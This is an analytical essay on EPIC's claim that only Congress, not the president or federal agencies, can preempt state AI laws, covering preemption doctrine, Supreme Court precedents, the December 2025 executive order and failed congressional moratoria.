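# EPIC's case that no president or federal agency can cancel state AI laws

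## How federal law can override a state law

Since December 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has tried to hold back state laws on artificial intelligence with an executive order, lawsuits, agency statements and threats to broadband grants. Congress has passed no statute that overrides those laws, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington, argues that the executive branch has no power to hold them back in this way. The administration wants one light national standard to replace the many state ones, and its officials say existing federal law overrides some of the state laws.

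The short form of EPIC's position, that no president or agency can erase a state AI law, comes from the headline of *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a profile of EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, in the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast. Butler's own wording is a little more careful. Four days after Trump signed the order, Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, denied that a president can "eliminate" state laws and wrote that the order could not preempt any of them "directly". Whether he is right depends on preemption law, which is much older than AI.

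### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides a state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The clause does not list executive orders or agency statements. Much of the argument between EPIC and the administration is about how far an order or statement can draw legal force from a source that the clause does list.

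Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress from their own research service, divide preemption into express and implied, and implied preemption into field and conflict. Immigration law happens to have a real example of each, and the justices discussed all of them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020):

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 has a clause that preempts state penalties on employers who hire unauthorized workers, with an exception for licensing laws.
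- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. The registration of foreign nationals is such a subject, so a state cannot run its own registration scheme alongside the federal one.
- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Arizona made it a crime for an unauthorized immigrant to work. Congress had chosen to penalize the employers and had not made the work itself a crime, and in 2012 the Court held that Arizona's law had to yield.

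In the Arizona case, Congress preempted a state law by leaving something out of a federal statute. The Court could treat the omission as a decision only because the statute covered hiring in detail. Without a statute, courts have nothing to interpret. The majority in *Garcia* made this point by repeating an older formula, that there is no preemption "*in vacuo*", or in a vacuum.

Congress has enacted no general scheme for regulating AI, which mostly helps EPIC's case. There is little support for arguing that federal law fills the field or that Congress deliberately chose to leave AI companies alone. But the lack of a federal AI law doesn't fully answer the administration, because general statutes can also override state laws. For example, the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI companies, and a state AI law that truly conflicted with it would give way even though the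 legislators who wrote the ban had never heard of AI.

In doubtful cases, judges can also apply the presumption against preemption. They assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it made that purpose clear. Defenders of state consumer-protection laws would like to use this presumption, but they can't count on it. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone in some cases and ignored it in others. After a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts stopped applying it to statutes with an express preemption clause. Congress might one day write such a statute for AI.

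### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the people who work in the executive branch. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examined a leaked draft of the December 2025 order. Bullock wrote that an executive order can announce the executive branch's policy and tell officials what to do, but it is not a law enacted by Congress, and a president generally cannot use one to preempt state laws. Bullock added that the draft did not claim to do so. Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation* that courts can also review whether an order stays within the president's constitutional authority.

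The leading case on the limits of such orders, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), did not involve the states. In April 1952, with a national steel strike hours away, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the companies sued. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue the order had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Black found it in neither, and the Court ruled against the seizure. Congress had voted down a power of seizure in 1947, when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act on labor relations, and this counted against Truman.

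Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a framework that courts still use. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization and the least when acting against its expressed or implied will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain and long inaction by Congress can help the president's case.

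Half a century later, a president did try to set aside state law. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling. Texas refused to do so for José Medellín, one of the 51, who was under a death sentence there for murder. The state's rules barred a second application of the kind he had filed.

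The state won. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), called Bush's aims "plainly compelling" and held that they made no difference. The treaties behind the international ruling needed legislation before they could bind state courts, and only Congress could legislate. Nor could Bush rely on the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, since that is a power to carry out laws and not to make them. (The lawyer who argued Texas's side was the state's solicitor general, Ted Cruz, who as a senator in 2025 championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. There is no contradiction in that. Cruz sought the ban from Congress.)

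The precedent fits EPIC's argument very closely, but Roberts left room for exceptions. The majority decided only the case in front of it, and in a footnote it agreed with the dissenters that it was hard to believe a president acting under a ratified treaty could *never* set aside state law.

Five years before *Medellín*, California lost *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi* (2003) in the U.S. Supreme Court. The state required insurers to disclose information about Holocaust-era policies. The federal government had negotiated executive agreements with European governments for handling claims on such policies. A president makes an executive agreement with another country without sending a treaty to the Senate. Congress had passed no statute that displaced California's law, but the justices struck it down by five votes to four because it interfered with foreign policy as the president had expressed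 it in the agreements. Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* says that valid executive agreements can preempt state law just as treaties can. Some scholars thought the decision was a serious mistake. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs*, Denning and Ramsey accused the Court of inventing a new presidential power.

A president can therefore sometimes displace a state law without Congress, but on the present facts Trump could not displace a state AI law this way. In *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court confined this line of cases to agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals, a practice that goes back more than 200 years and that Congress has long accepted. The December 2025 order, by contrast, is an instruction to American officials about state laws. A future agreement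 about AI with another government might come closer to *Garamendi*, but it would still lack that history of practice.

In *Garcia*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law must yield when it conflicts with the priorities of federal officials. Kansas had convicted three men of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The men, who had no permission to work in the United States, argued among other things that Congress had left it to federal authorities to decide whether to pursue such workers. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the laws of the United States, not to the enforcement "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

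That sentence closely fits the AI dispute, but there are reasons to give it less weight. The Court was closely divided. Willamette Law Online's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) lists five justices behind Alito's opinion and four behind a partial dissent by Justice Stephen Breyer. A commentator on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, pointed out that the remark seemed irrelevant to the outcome, because federal agents had helped with the Kansas prosecutions and the federal government had taken Kansas's side. A later court could treat the remark as an aside. It would find it harder to dismiss the underlying rule that preemption must stem from the Constitution or a valid statute, for which the Court cited a string of its earlier decisions.

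### What an agency can do

Unlike presidents, federal agencies often receive power from Congress to make binding rules. A valid rule can override state law because a statute authorizes it. Two decisions about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, show when an agency can and cannot do this.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, which had told state regulators how to calculate the depreciation of telephone equipment, a figure used in setting the price of local calls. The Communications Act of 1934 had left telephone service within a state to that state's regulators. The FCC argued that its method would serve federal policy better, but the Court held that an agency cannot give itself power that Congress withheld.

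Two years later, in *City of New York v. FCC* (1988), the agency won. It had set technical standards for the quality of cable television signals and forbidden cities to impose stricter ones. The justices unanimously upheld the ban. A 1984 cable statute had authorized the FCC to set such standards, and Congress had passed it knowing that the agency had been overriding local standards for about a decade.

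Agencies can and do override state and local law when Congress has given them the power, so "no agency can" is too broad if read literally. EPIC's own filings make a narrower argument, based on what Congress has authorized each agency to do. In December 2025, EPIC and two other groups told the FCC that Congress had granted it no jurisdiction to preempt state AI rules, according to a summary by EPIC (2026). In July 2026, EPIC addressed the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) denies that the FTC can preempt state law directly, least of all through a policy statement, which is an agency's published interpretation of the law and does not itself have the force of law.

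Bullock describes the general rule in much the same way, but adds that Congress can grant an agency the power to preempt either expressly or by implication. An agency therefore doesn't need a statute that mentions preemption. It needs a grant of authority that covers the subject and a rule that validly uses that authority. For AI, the main difficulty is finding such a grant.

The federal government can also act against a state law in two ways that don't involve preemption. The Justice Department can ask a court to hold that the law violates the Constitution directly, for example by placing an excessive burden on interstate commerce. A department that hands out grants can try to attach conditions to them. Either could end a state law or its enforcement without any official having "erased" it, so the headline version of EPIC's claim could be largely correct and still offer a state little reassurance.

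### The state laws at stake

EPIC told the FTC that more than half of the states have enacted some kind of AI law. Citing a National Conference of State Legislatures database, it said legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in 2026 as of July.

These totals are a poor measure of what companies have to obey. They count bills, and more than 80 percent of the bills did not become law, according to EPIC. Many would regulate no one. EPIC's examples include an Alaska resolution on a legislative task force and a Florida resolution recognizing the Tampa Bay area as "CyberBay", a region for cybersecurity and AI. The totals also include bills that appropriate money for state agencies to buy AI tools.

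The measures that do impose duties fall roughly into these groups:

- Rules for particular uses, such as crimes of impersonation by deepfake, extra penalties for sexual deepfakes, and safeguards for children who talk to chatbots.
- Disclosure rules. A company must tell people that it is using AI in a decision about them, or that AI generated what they are looking at. Utah, New York, Washington, Colorado and California all have some version.
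- Rules on high-stakes decisions, which build on older consumer-protection and civil rights law to prevent discrimination by software in matters such as hiring and lending. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state has since replaced, was the best-known.
- Transparency rules for the companies that build the most capable models, such as California's S.B. 53 of 2025.

Rules on hiring or lending apply mainly to deployers, the companies that use an AI system on applicants, customers or workers, while S.B. 53 applies to developers, the companies that build the systems. EPIC stresses that most of the proposals are narrow, which seems fair judging by its own examples, although a company that operates in every state has to keep track of the narrow ones too.

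State AI laws include deepfake crimes, chatbot safeguards for children and reporting duties for model developers. These have little in common apart from the technology, so it is hard to think of an existing federal statute that conflicts with all of them. Anyone who wants to override them all has to go to Congress, and supporters of preemption did so twice in 2025.

### Two refusals in Congress

Their first attempt was in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's agenda. Under section 43201(c) of the original version, quoted in Hung (2026), no state "or political subdivision" could enforce its laws regulating AI for ten years, so the ban also covered cities and counties. This moratorium, or temporary ban, came with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

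In the Senate, Cruz took up the moratorium and tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants for internet access. Bullock notes that by the final drafts, a state that regulated AI would have risked its BEAD money only if it chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding. Among the objections to this milder version, EPIC cites a late-June letter from seventeen Republican governors to the leaders of Congress. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to remove the moratorium.

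The second attempt came in the autumn, with the defense authorization bill. Congress passes this bill every year, which makes it a tempting place to attach a measure that could not pass alone. Reports that House Republican leaders were considering this route appeared on November 17, and Trump backed the idea on social media the next day, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he intended to include a version of the moratorium. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders about the plan, and a coalition of some 300 state policymakers opposed it in a letter. According to Butler, the plan also lacked support among the Republicans and Democrats drafting the bill. Republicans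 had dropped it by early December.

*Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), by the lobbying firm McGuireWoods Consulting, says these failures prompted the administration to act without Congress. Butler likewise reads the order as an admission that the legislation was doomed. The dates complicate this account slightly, because the draft order leaked on November 19, two days after the first reports about the defense bill. The White House was therefore already preparing to go around Congress while still asking it to act. Trump signed the final version on December 11.

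Congress's two refusals in 2025 to preempt state AI laws would carry some weight in court. Black held Congress's 1947 vote against Truman, and EPIC argues similarly from the 2025 votes. But in 1947 Congress had also enacted a different procedure for labor disputes, from which Truman was departing, whereas in 2025 it enacted nothing on state AI laws either way. A judge might well place a president who claimed to override those laws in Jackson's zone of twilight rather than in open defiance of Congress. The failure of the bills is more useful to EPIC because it left no AI preemption statute for an executive order to carry out.

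## EPIC's case: only Congress can override the states, and it should set a minimum

EPIC was founded in 1994 and works through research, advocacy and lawsuits. Butler, a litigator, joined EPIC in 2011 and took charge of it in 2021, according to his biography for the Senate Judiciary Committee (Butler, 2025). Before taking charge, he ran its court cases and its amicus program, which files briefs in cases between other parties. According to EPIC's staff profile *Alan Butler*, the Supreme Court cited one of his briefs in *Riley v. California*, the unanimous decision that protects cell phones from searches without a warrant.

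Broadband Breakfast published the November 2026 article with the headline about presidents and agencies to preview a panel at its own conference on December 1. It assembled the article from statements EPIC had made over the previous year, not from a new lawsuit or filing. Butler shared the panel with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate about whether Congress should set a single national framework or let states keep their own consumer protections. EPIC has a position on that question and on the separate question of whether a president can override the states.

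### Who has the power

The fullest version of the legal argument is in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which the group sent to the FTC on July 31. Butler's op-ed of December 15, 2025 adds a final step. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. The Constitution "places all lawmaking power in the legislative branch".
2. Congress has passed no federal law preempting state AI laws, and its attempts to stop the states have failed.
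3. The White House cannot "dictate legislative action", either by executive order or through the agencies.
4. The administration and its allies in Congress keep pushing for new legal limits on state AI laws, which shows they know that current law doesn't meaningfully limit them.

Some people who want to override the states agree with much of EPIC's view of who has the power to do so, but disagree with EPIC about how to use it. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group that favors preemption, told the White House science office that the FCC lacks the statutory authority to preempt state AI laws. Jung (2026), one of the group's lawyers, wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding the states will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

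EPIC is right that lawmaking belongs to Congress, but Congress can delegate part of that power to an agency. EPIC's case against the agencies therefore depends on its narrower arguments that Congress has given neither the FCC nor the FTC such power over AI.

EPIC is also right that Congress has enacted nothing designed to override state AI laws. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* explains that the federal power over interstate commerce preempts nothing until Congress passes a law. EPIC's case is weakest on older, general legislation such as the FTC's own statute, which the agency believes already conflicts with some state AI laws. EPIC rejects that view, and so does the International Center for Law and Economics, a free-market research group, which told the FTC that established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly" with the statute.

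EPIC's phrase about dictating legislative action conflates asking Congress for a law with acting as though Congress had already passed one. The Constitution directs presidents to recommend measures to Congress, and they may ask for whatever they like. The administration's framework of March 20, 2026 was a set of such recommendations, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), EPIC pointed out that the framework on its own changes no federal or state law, but also accused the White House of encroaching on the legislature's powers. It is hard to see how a document that changes no law could encroach on those powers.

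The objection works better against the December 2025 order, which tells agencies to act. The Record's *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation* (2025) quotes a social media post by John Davisson, then EPIC's director of litigation, saying that the order identifies no legal authority that would let the executive branch preempt state laws. Butler was right that a president cannot eliminate state laws, but the word "eliminate", which he put in quotation marks, comes from the title of a draft, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The White House signed the order under a milder title, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", so Butler was partly answering a title it had dropped.

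Butler then considered what the order's instructions could achieve and answered "not many" things. He assumed that the Commerce Department cannot withhold broadband money on its own authority. The FCC, in his view, regulates communications providers and not AI companies. He denied that any state has the kind of law the order asks the FTC to address, one that forces AI models to alter truthful outputs. He argued that the Justice Department has no right to sue over these laws by itself and would most likely join suits that companies had brought. Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* reported that the department did join such a suit in the spring of 2026, a challenge to Colorado's AI Act by Elon Musk's company xAI. This matched Butler's forecast, though it doesn't prove his view that the department could not have sued on its own.

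### Does asking for a law admit that there is none?

The least secure part of Butler's argument is his inference, from the push for legislation, that the administration knows it has little legal support. He reasons the same way about the broadband money. He says the main aim of Senator Cruz's bill was to impose such a funding restriction through legislation, so "we can assume" that the Commerce Department cannot already impose one.

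People ask for new laws for many reasons besides believing the old ones are useless. One reason is that a statute is quicker. The Justice Department would have to fight the state laws case by case, in different courts and through appeals, while one act of Congress could settle the matter for all of them. An administration would have good reason to want the act even if it felt sure of winning every case, and more reason if it thought its chances were about even.

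The administration's public position also contradicts what Butler says the administration knows. A month after the order, the attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memorandum, Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the unit is to challenge state laws that unduly interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal statutes and regulations, and any others the attorney general finds a legal theory for challenging. Officials may be wrong about the law or may be bluffing, but they have put in writing that current law limits the states.

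EPIC's own conduct is probably the best reason to doubt the inference. In its comments to the FTC, EPIC argued that algorithmic discrimination probably already violates the FTC Act, and that discrimination based on race, sex or disability has been illegal for decades. Yet it supports new state laws against discrimination by AI systems, which it describes as building on existing law to clarify when a practice is unlawful. That is a sensible reason to legislate, and it doesn't amount to an admission that discriminatory software is legal today. It is fair to apply the same standard to the White House.

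Still, it would be strange to demand a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws if existing law already blocked most of them, so the demand suggests that the administration doesn't expect the courts to give it everything it wants. But this is only evidence of what officials expect, and a judge would have to decide each preemption claim without it. EPIC could drop the point with little harm to its case, which rests on the absence of a statute and the limits on what each agency can do.

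### Why EPIC wants the states to keep regulating

EPIC opposed preemption before the president tried to act alone. In May 2025, EPIC (2025) joined more than 140 organizations in a letter against the ten-year moratorium, which Butler called "a gift to Big Tech". When Senators Cruz and Blackburn proposed a softer version at the end of June, EPIC (2025) objected that it spared only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so states might still be unable to enforce protections for artists' voices or laws against child sexual abuse material. Congress had the power to pass either version, but EPIC argued that state regulation was better than a ban.

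The most general argument is that nobody knows yet how to regulate AI. Butler says the basic principle for regulating a complex system is to start small, see what works and adjust. States can do this in parallel. One can require disclosures, another can write rules for therapy chatbots, and a third can copy whichever works better. Congress can later copy the best of these laws. A moratorium with no replacement stops this learning and leaves the harms in place.

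Butler and EPIC both use the usual phrase for this, "laboratories of democracy", which goes back to a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis. EPIC overstates the idea's legal weight when it tells the FTC that the American system "expressly" allows states this role, since the Constitution contains no such words. The idea is a strong policy argument, at least where a mistake in one state does little damage elsewhere.

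Butler also doubts that any federal proposal fits the administration's slogan, "ONE RULE". The proposals he had seen in December 2025 were several overlapping sets of rules. California alone had passed more than a dozen new AI laws that year, because chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software raise different problems. Even the order's list of subjects that states should still be able to regulate was unfinished, ending with "other topics as shall be determined".

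Butler wrote that there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing state laws, or that they struggle to be heard in state capitals, given the hundreds of millions of dollars they have put into political action committees. EPIC adds that California is still home to most of the country's technology and AI companies, even though it has one of the largest collections of AI laws of any state. Most of the enacted laws that EPIC describes require disclosure, which costs less than redesigning a product. EPIC also argues that clear duties can make development less risky because companies know what the law requires.

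This answers the claim that state laws are driving the industry out, but it is weaker evidence about cost. The companies were in California before the laws were passed, and most of the laws are too new to have had much effect. Colorado's AI Act, which companies complained about most, never took effect in its original form, so there is no record of anyone complying or failing to comply with it. According to the attorney general's memorandum, 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, which are not the firms with money for political committees. Butler can fairly say that the other side hasn't proved its case, but he hasn't shown that the burden is small.

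EPIC's next reason is that companies have already had a chance to regulate themselves. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety pledges. EPIC told the FTC that all seven failed to live up to their commitments, and that state legislators had to step in. It cites only one article for this, published by MIT Technology Review a year after the pledges, which is weak support for accusations against seven companies. EPIC's underlying point needs less proof, because a state attorney general can sue a company for breaking a law, but courts usually can't enforce a voluntary pledge.

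The harms are easier to document. EPIC's examples include a woman who lost an apartment because of an AI-generated tenant score, and lawsuits over an insurer's use of AI to deny care to elderly patients. EPIC also cites a July 2026 poll by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that campaigns for such rules. Of those polled, 75 percent supported making companies prove that AI systems used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate, and 66 percent supported testing for racial and gender bias before use. The figures show that such rules are popular, but not which level of government people want to write them. A strong federal law could satisfy the same respondents.

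### A federal minimum

EPIC would welcome a strong federal law and has endorsed the People-First Chatbot Act, a bill in Congress that would protect chatbot users' data and hold companies accountable for harm. But it opposes a federal law that stops states from going further. The day after Trump signed the order, Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, said in EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) that Congress can set a national standard "without taking away state authority". She said federal law can set "a strong floor" and leave states free to address new risks.

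Under floor preemption, federal law sets a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor that states may exceed, and many do. Under ceiling preemption, federal law sets a maximum, and states may not require more.

Fitzgerald's main argument for a floor rather than a ceiling, given in Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026), is that Congress usually acts slowly. If Congress sets a ceiling and the technology then changes, nobody can respond until Congress returns to the subject, which may take decades. With a floor, a state can respond the next year. The drawback is that companies still don't get a single national rule, since any state may go above the minimum.

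A federal minimum also fits awkwardly with EPIC's praise of states as laboratories, because it lets them experiment with stricter rules but not lighter ones. EPIC doesn't defer to every state's choice either. In EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald told Congress that the spread of similar privacy laws across Republican and Democratic states was a sign of "Big Tech's influence" and not an endorsement of those laws. When Colorado replaced its AI Act, EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticized the legislature for removing "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC wants more protection, and backs the states because they have provided more of it than Congress has. That position is consistent, but it makes the appeal to state experiments a supporting argument rather than the foundation of EPIC's case.

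Butler has not always insisted that federal law set only a minimum, either. In the op-ed, he contrasted the administration's plans with earlier bipartisan talks on a federal privacy law that would have preserved state authority outside its specific scope. Within that scope, the federal standard would presumably have overridden state law. He appears to find a federal ceiling on state rules more tolerable if it is narrow and the federal rules are strong than if it is broad and they are weak.

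Broad preemption clauses alarm Butler most. If only Congress can override the states, a loosely worded act of Congress is a greater danger to them than any executive order. Much of the op-ed's last part is about Congress, where a House committee was considering 18 online safety bills that week. The House versions of two of them, the Kids Online Safety Act and an update to the children's privacy law known as COPPA, would bar any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Butler argued that nearly every rule for a technology company relates to its data or its design, so a court could use that phrase to throw out state laws on privacy, competition and AI that the sponsors never mentioned. Judges look to what Congress intended, and the bills' supporters had announced that they wanted one federal rulebook. His fear is more plausible because several appeals courts have stopped applying the presumption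 against preemption to express preemption clauses.

### EPIC's answers to each federal move

According to a Broadband Breakfast subheading, EPIC "has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025". The table lists the main federal moves and EPIC's responses. It starts slightly earlier, with the FCC's inquiry on wired networks, which the FCC released on September 30, 2025, according to comments by state attorneys general that the California Attorney General published.

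| Date of move | Federal move | EPIC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | FCC raises preemption of state AI rules in proceedings on wired and wireless networks | EPIC objects with two other groups on December 18, 2025, and alone on January 15, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the order | EPIC condemns it on December 12; op-ed by Butler on December 15 |
| December 2025 | House committee considers online safety bills with broad preemption | Op-ed by Butler warns against the "relates to" clause |
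| January 9, 2026 | Attorney general creates the AI Litigation Task Force | No separate answer found |
| March 20, 2026 | White House publishes its legislative framework | EPIC rejects it the same day |
| Spring 2026 | Justice Department joins xAI's suit against Colorado, which then rewrites its law | EPIC criticizes the rewrite and describes the suit on May 14 |
| Spring 2026 | House Republicans propose the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would preempt state laws | Fitzgerald testifies against it on June 3 |
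| June 4, 2026 | Two House members release a draft of the Great American AI Act | None found |
| July 1, 2026 | FTC votes to seek comment on its policy statement | EPIC asks the FTC on July 31 to rescind it |
| July 23, 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | None found |

The word "every" is nearly right for the executive branch. EPIC responded to the order, the framework, the FCC and the FTC, and each time it addressed who has the power to override state laws. The lack of a response to the attorney general's memorandum is a minor gap, since Butler had discussed the task force three weeks earlier.

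xAI's suit claimed that parts of Colorado's AI Act violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. EPIC reported those claims and noted that the rewrite of the act might make them moot, but it did not rebut them. Instead, it criticized the state legislature and Governor Jared Polis, who had supported the moratorium in Congress. The argument that only Congress can preempt state laws would not have helped much here, because a First Amendment claim doesn't depend on preemption.

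In Congress, EPIC fought the SECURE Data Act hard. EPIC (2026) reports Fitzgerald's testimony that passing it would be worse than passing no federal privacy law. But EPIC seems to have published nothing on the two bills that deal most directly with state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the first in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two weeks later, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 signatories urged Congress to reject the draft. EPIC is not among them, though it had signed the same organizer's letter against the moratorium a year before. In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed with the second, a formal bill that has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

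EPIC's absence from the letter proves little, since it may be negotiating in private or waiting for the text to settle. The summary of preemption attempts in EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* omits both bills, but this also proves little because the page is out of date and still describes Colorado's AI Act as though the state had never replaced it. On November 19, Trahan called for floor preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which is close to what Fitzgerald had asked for a year earlier. One of Broadband Breakfast's questions for the December panel was whether a test of which state laws are "more protective" would satisfy EPIC.

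## The case for one national rule

A federal minimum would still let every state demand more, which the administration and much of the technology industry want to prevent. They argue that an AI model is the same product in every state, so a few large states end up regulating it for the whole country. Trump gave the government's version of this argument in the December 2025 order, and the White House made a request to Congress based on it three months later.

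### Trump's reasons

The Federal Register published the official text of the order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump writes that American AI companies are in a race and that "excessive State regulation" is holding them back. He makes three complaints.

The first argument is that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. This is the most intuitive part of the case, since a start-up has far fewer lawyers than Google to read the same statutes.

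Trump also complains that states increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. His one example is Colorado's AI Act, whose ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Suppose a lender's software accurately predicts which borrowers will default, and the predicted rate differs between two racial groups. A law that penalizes unequal results gives the lender a reason to change the predictions, which could make them less accurate. Trump says only that this may happen, and Butler denies that any such law exists.

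Trump's last complaint is that some states regulate beyond their own borders. He gives no example, but Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer make the argument in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), a filing from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A company generally can't build fifty versions of a model, they write, so it builds one that satisfies the strictest large state. They call this the "Sacramento effect", after California's capital. Someone in Texas then uses a product shaped by California legislators they can't vote for. In the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, James Czerniawski objects for the same reason to letting "four politically homogenous states" (New York, California, Colorado and Illinois) set standards for all fifty.

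The order refers to "adversaries" without naming China, but Trump named it at the signing. "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi," he said, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. The comparison was awkward in a dispute about presidential power, because EPIC thinks the Constitution prevents one man from deciding alone. An article in Lawfare quotes Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that the United States must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates" if it wants to beat China. His objection is to strict rules, so it would also apply to a strict federal law.

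### The tasks and the exemptions

Most of the order consists of assignments:

| Section | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and laws to refer to the task force | March 11, 2026 |
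| 5(a) | Secretary of commerce | Issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money not needed for building networks | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All departments and agencies | Determine whether they may make other discretionary grants depend on a state not passing, or not enforcing, such laws | None |
| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
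| 7 | FTC chairman | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

Several of these tasks depend on the Commerce Department's list of state laws. The list determines which states could lose broadband money, and the FCC's time limit doesn't start until Commerce publishes it. The list must include any law that requires a model to alter truthful outputs, as well as laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The disclosure test could well cover more laws, because many of the state laws in force require companies to disclose something.

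Under Section 8, the advisers may not propose preempting lawful state laws on child safety, a state's own purchase and use of AI, or data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms). The list of exemptions ends with the open-ended "other topics" that Butler mocked.

These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation. Section 3 doesn't bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law, and section 4 doesn't bar Commerce from putting one on its list. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would protect "kid safety" and go after only "the most onerous examples" of state regulation. The administration could change its mind without amending the order.

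### The reply to EPIC

The order does not declare any state law void. It directs the attorney general to challenge state laws in court, where a judge decides. The FCC is to consider whether to adopt a standard, and the agencies are to consider whether they may attach conditions to grants. Commerce may withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and officials must carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law".

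The order told Commerce to issue a notice barring states with onerous laws from the BEAD funds, and Jung wrote in late June 2026 that Commerce had not done so. Press accounts sometimes blur this distinction. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), for example, describes the order itself as having barred those states. Section 7 comes closest to declaring state laws preempted, since the FTC "must explain the circumstances" in which its statute preempts certain state laws, which seems to assume that there are some. But that explanation would still be only an agency's reading of a statute.

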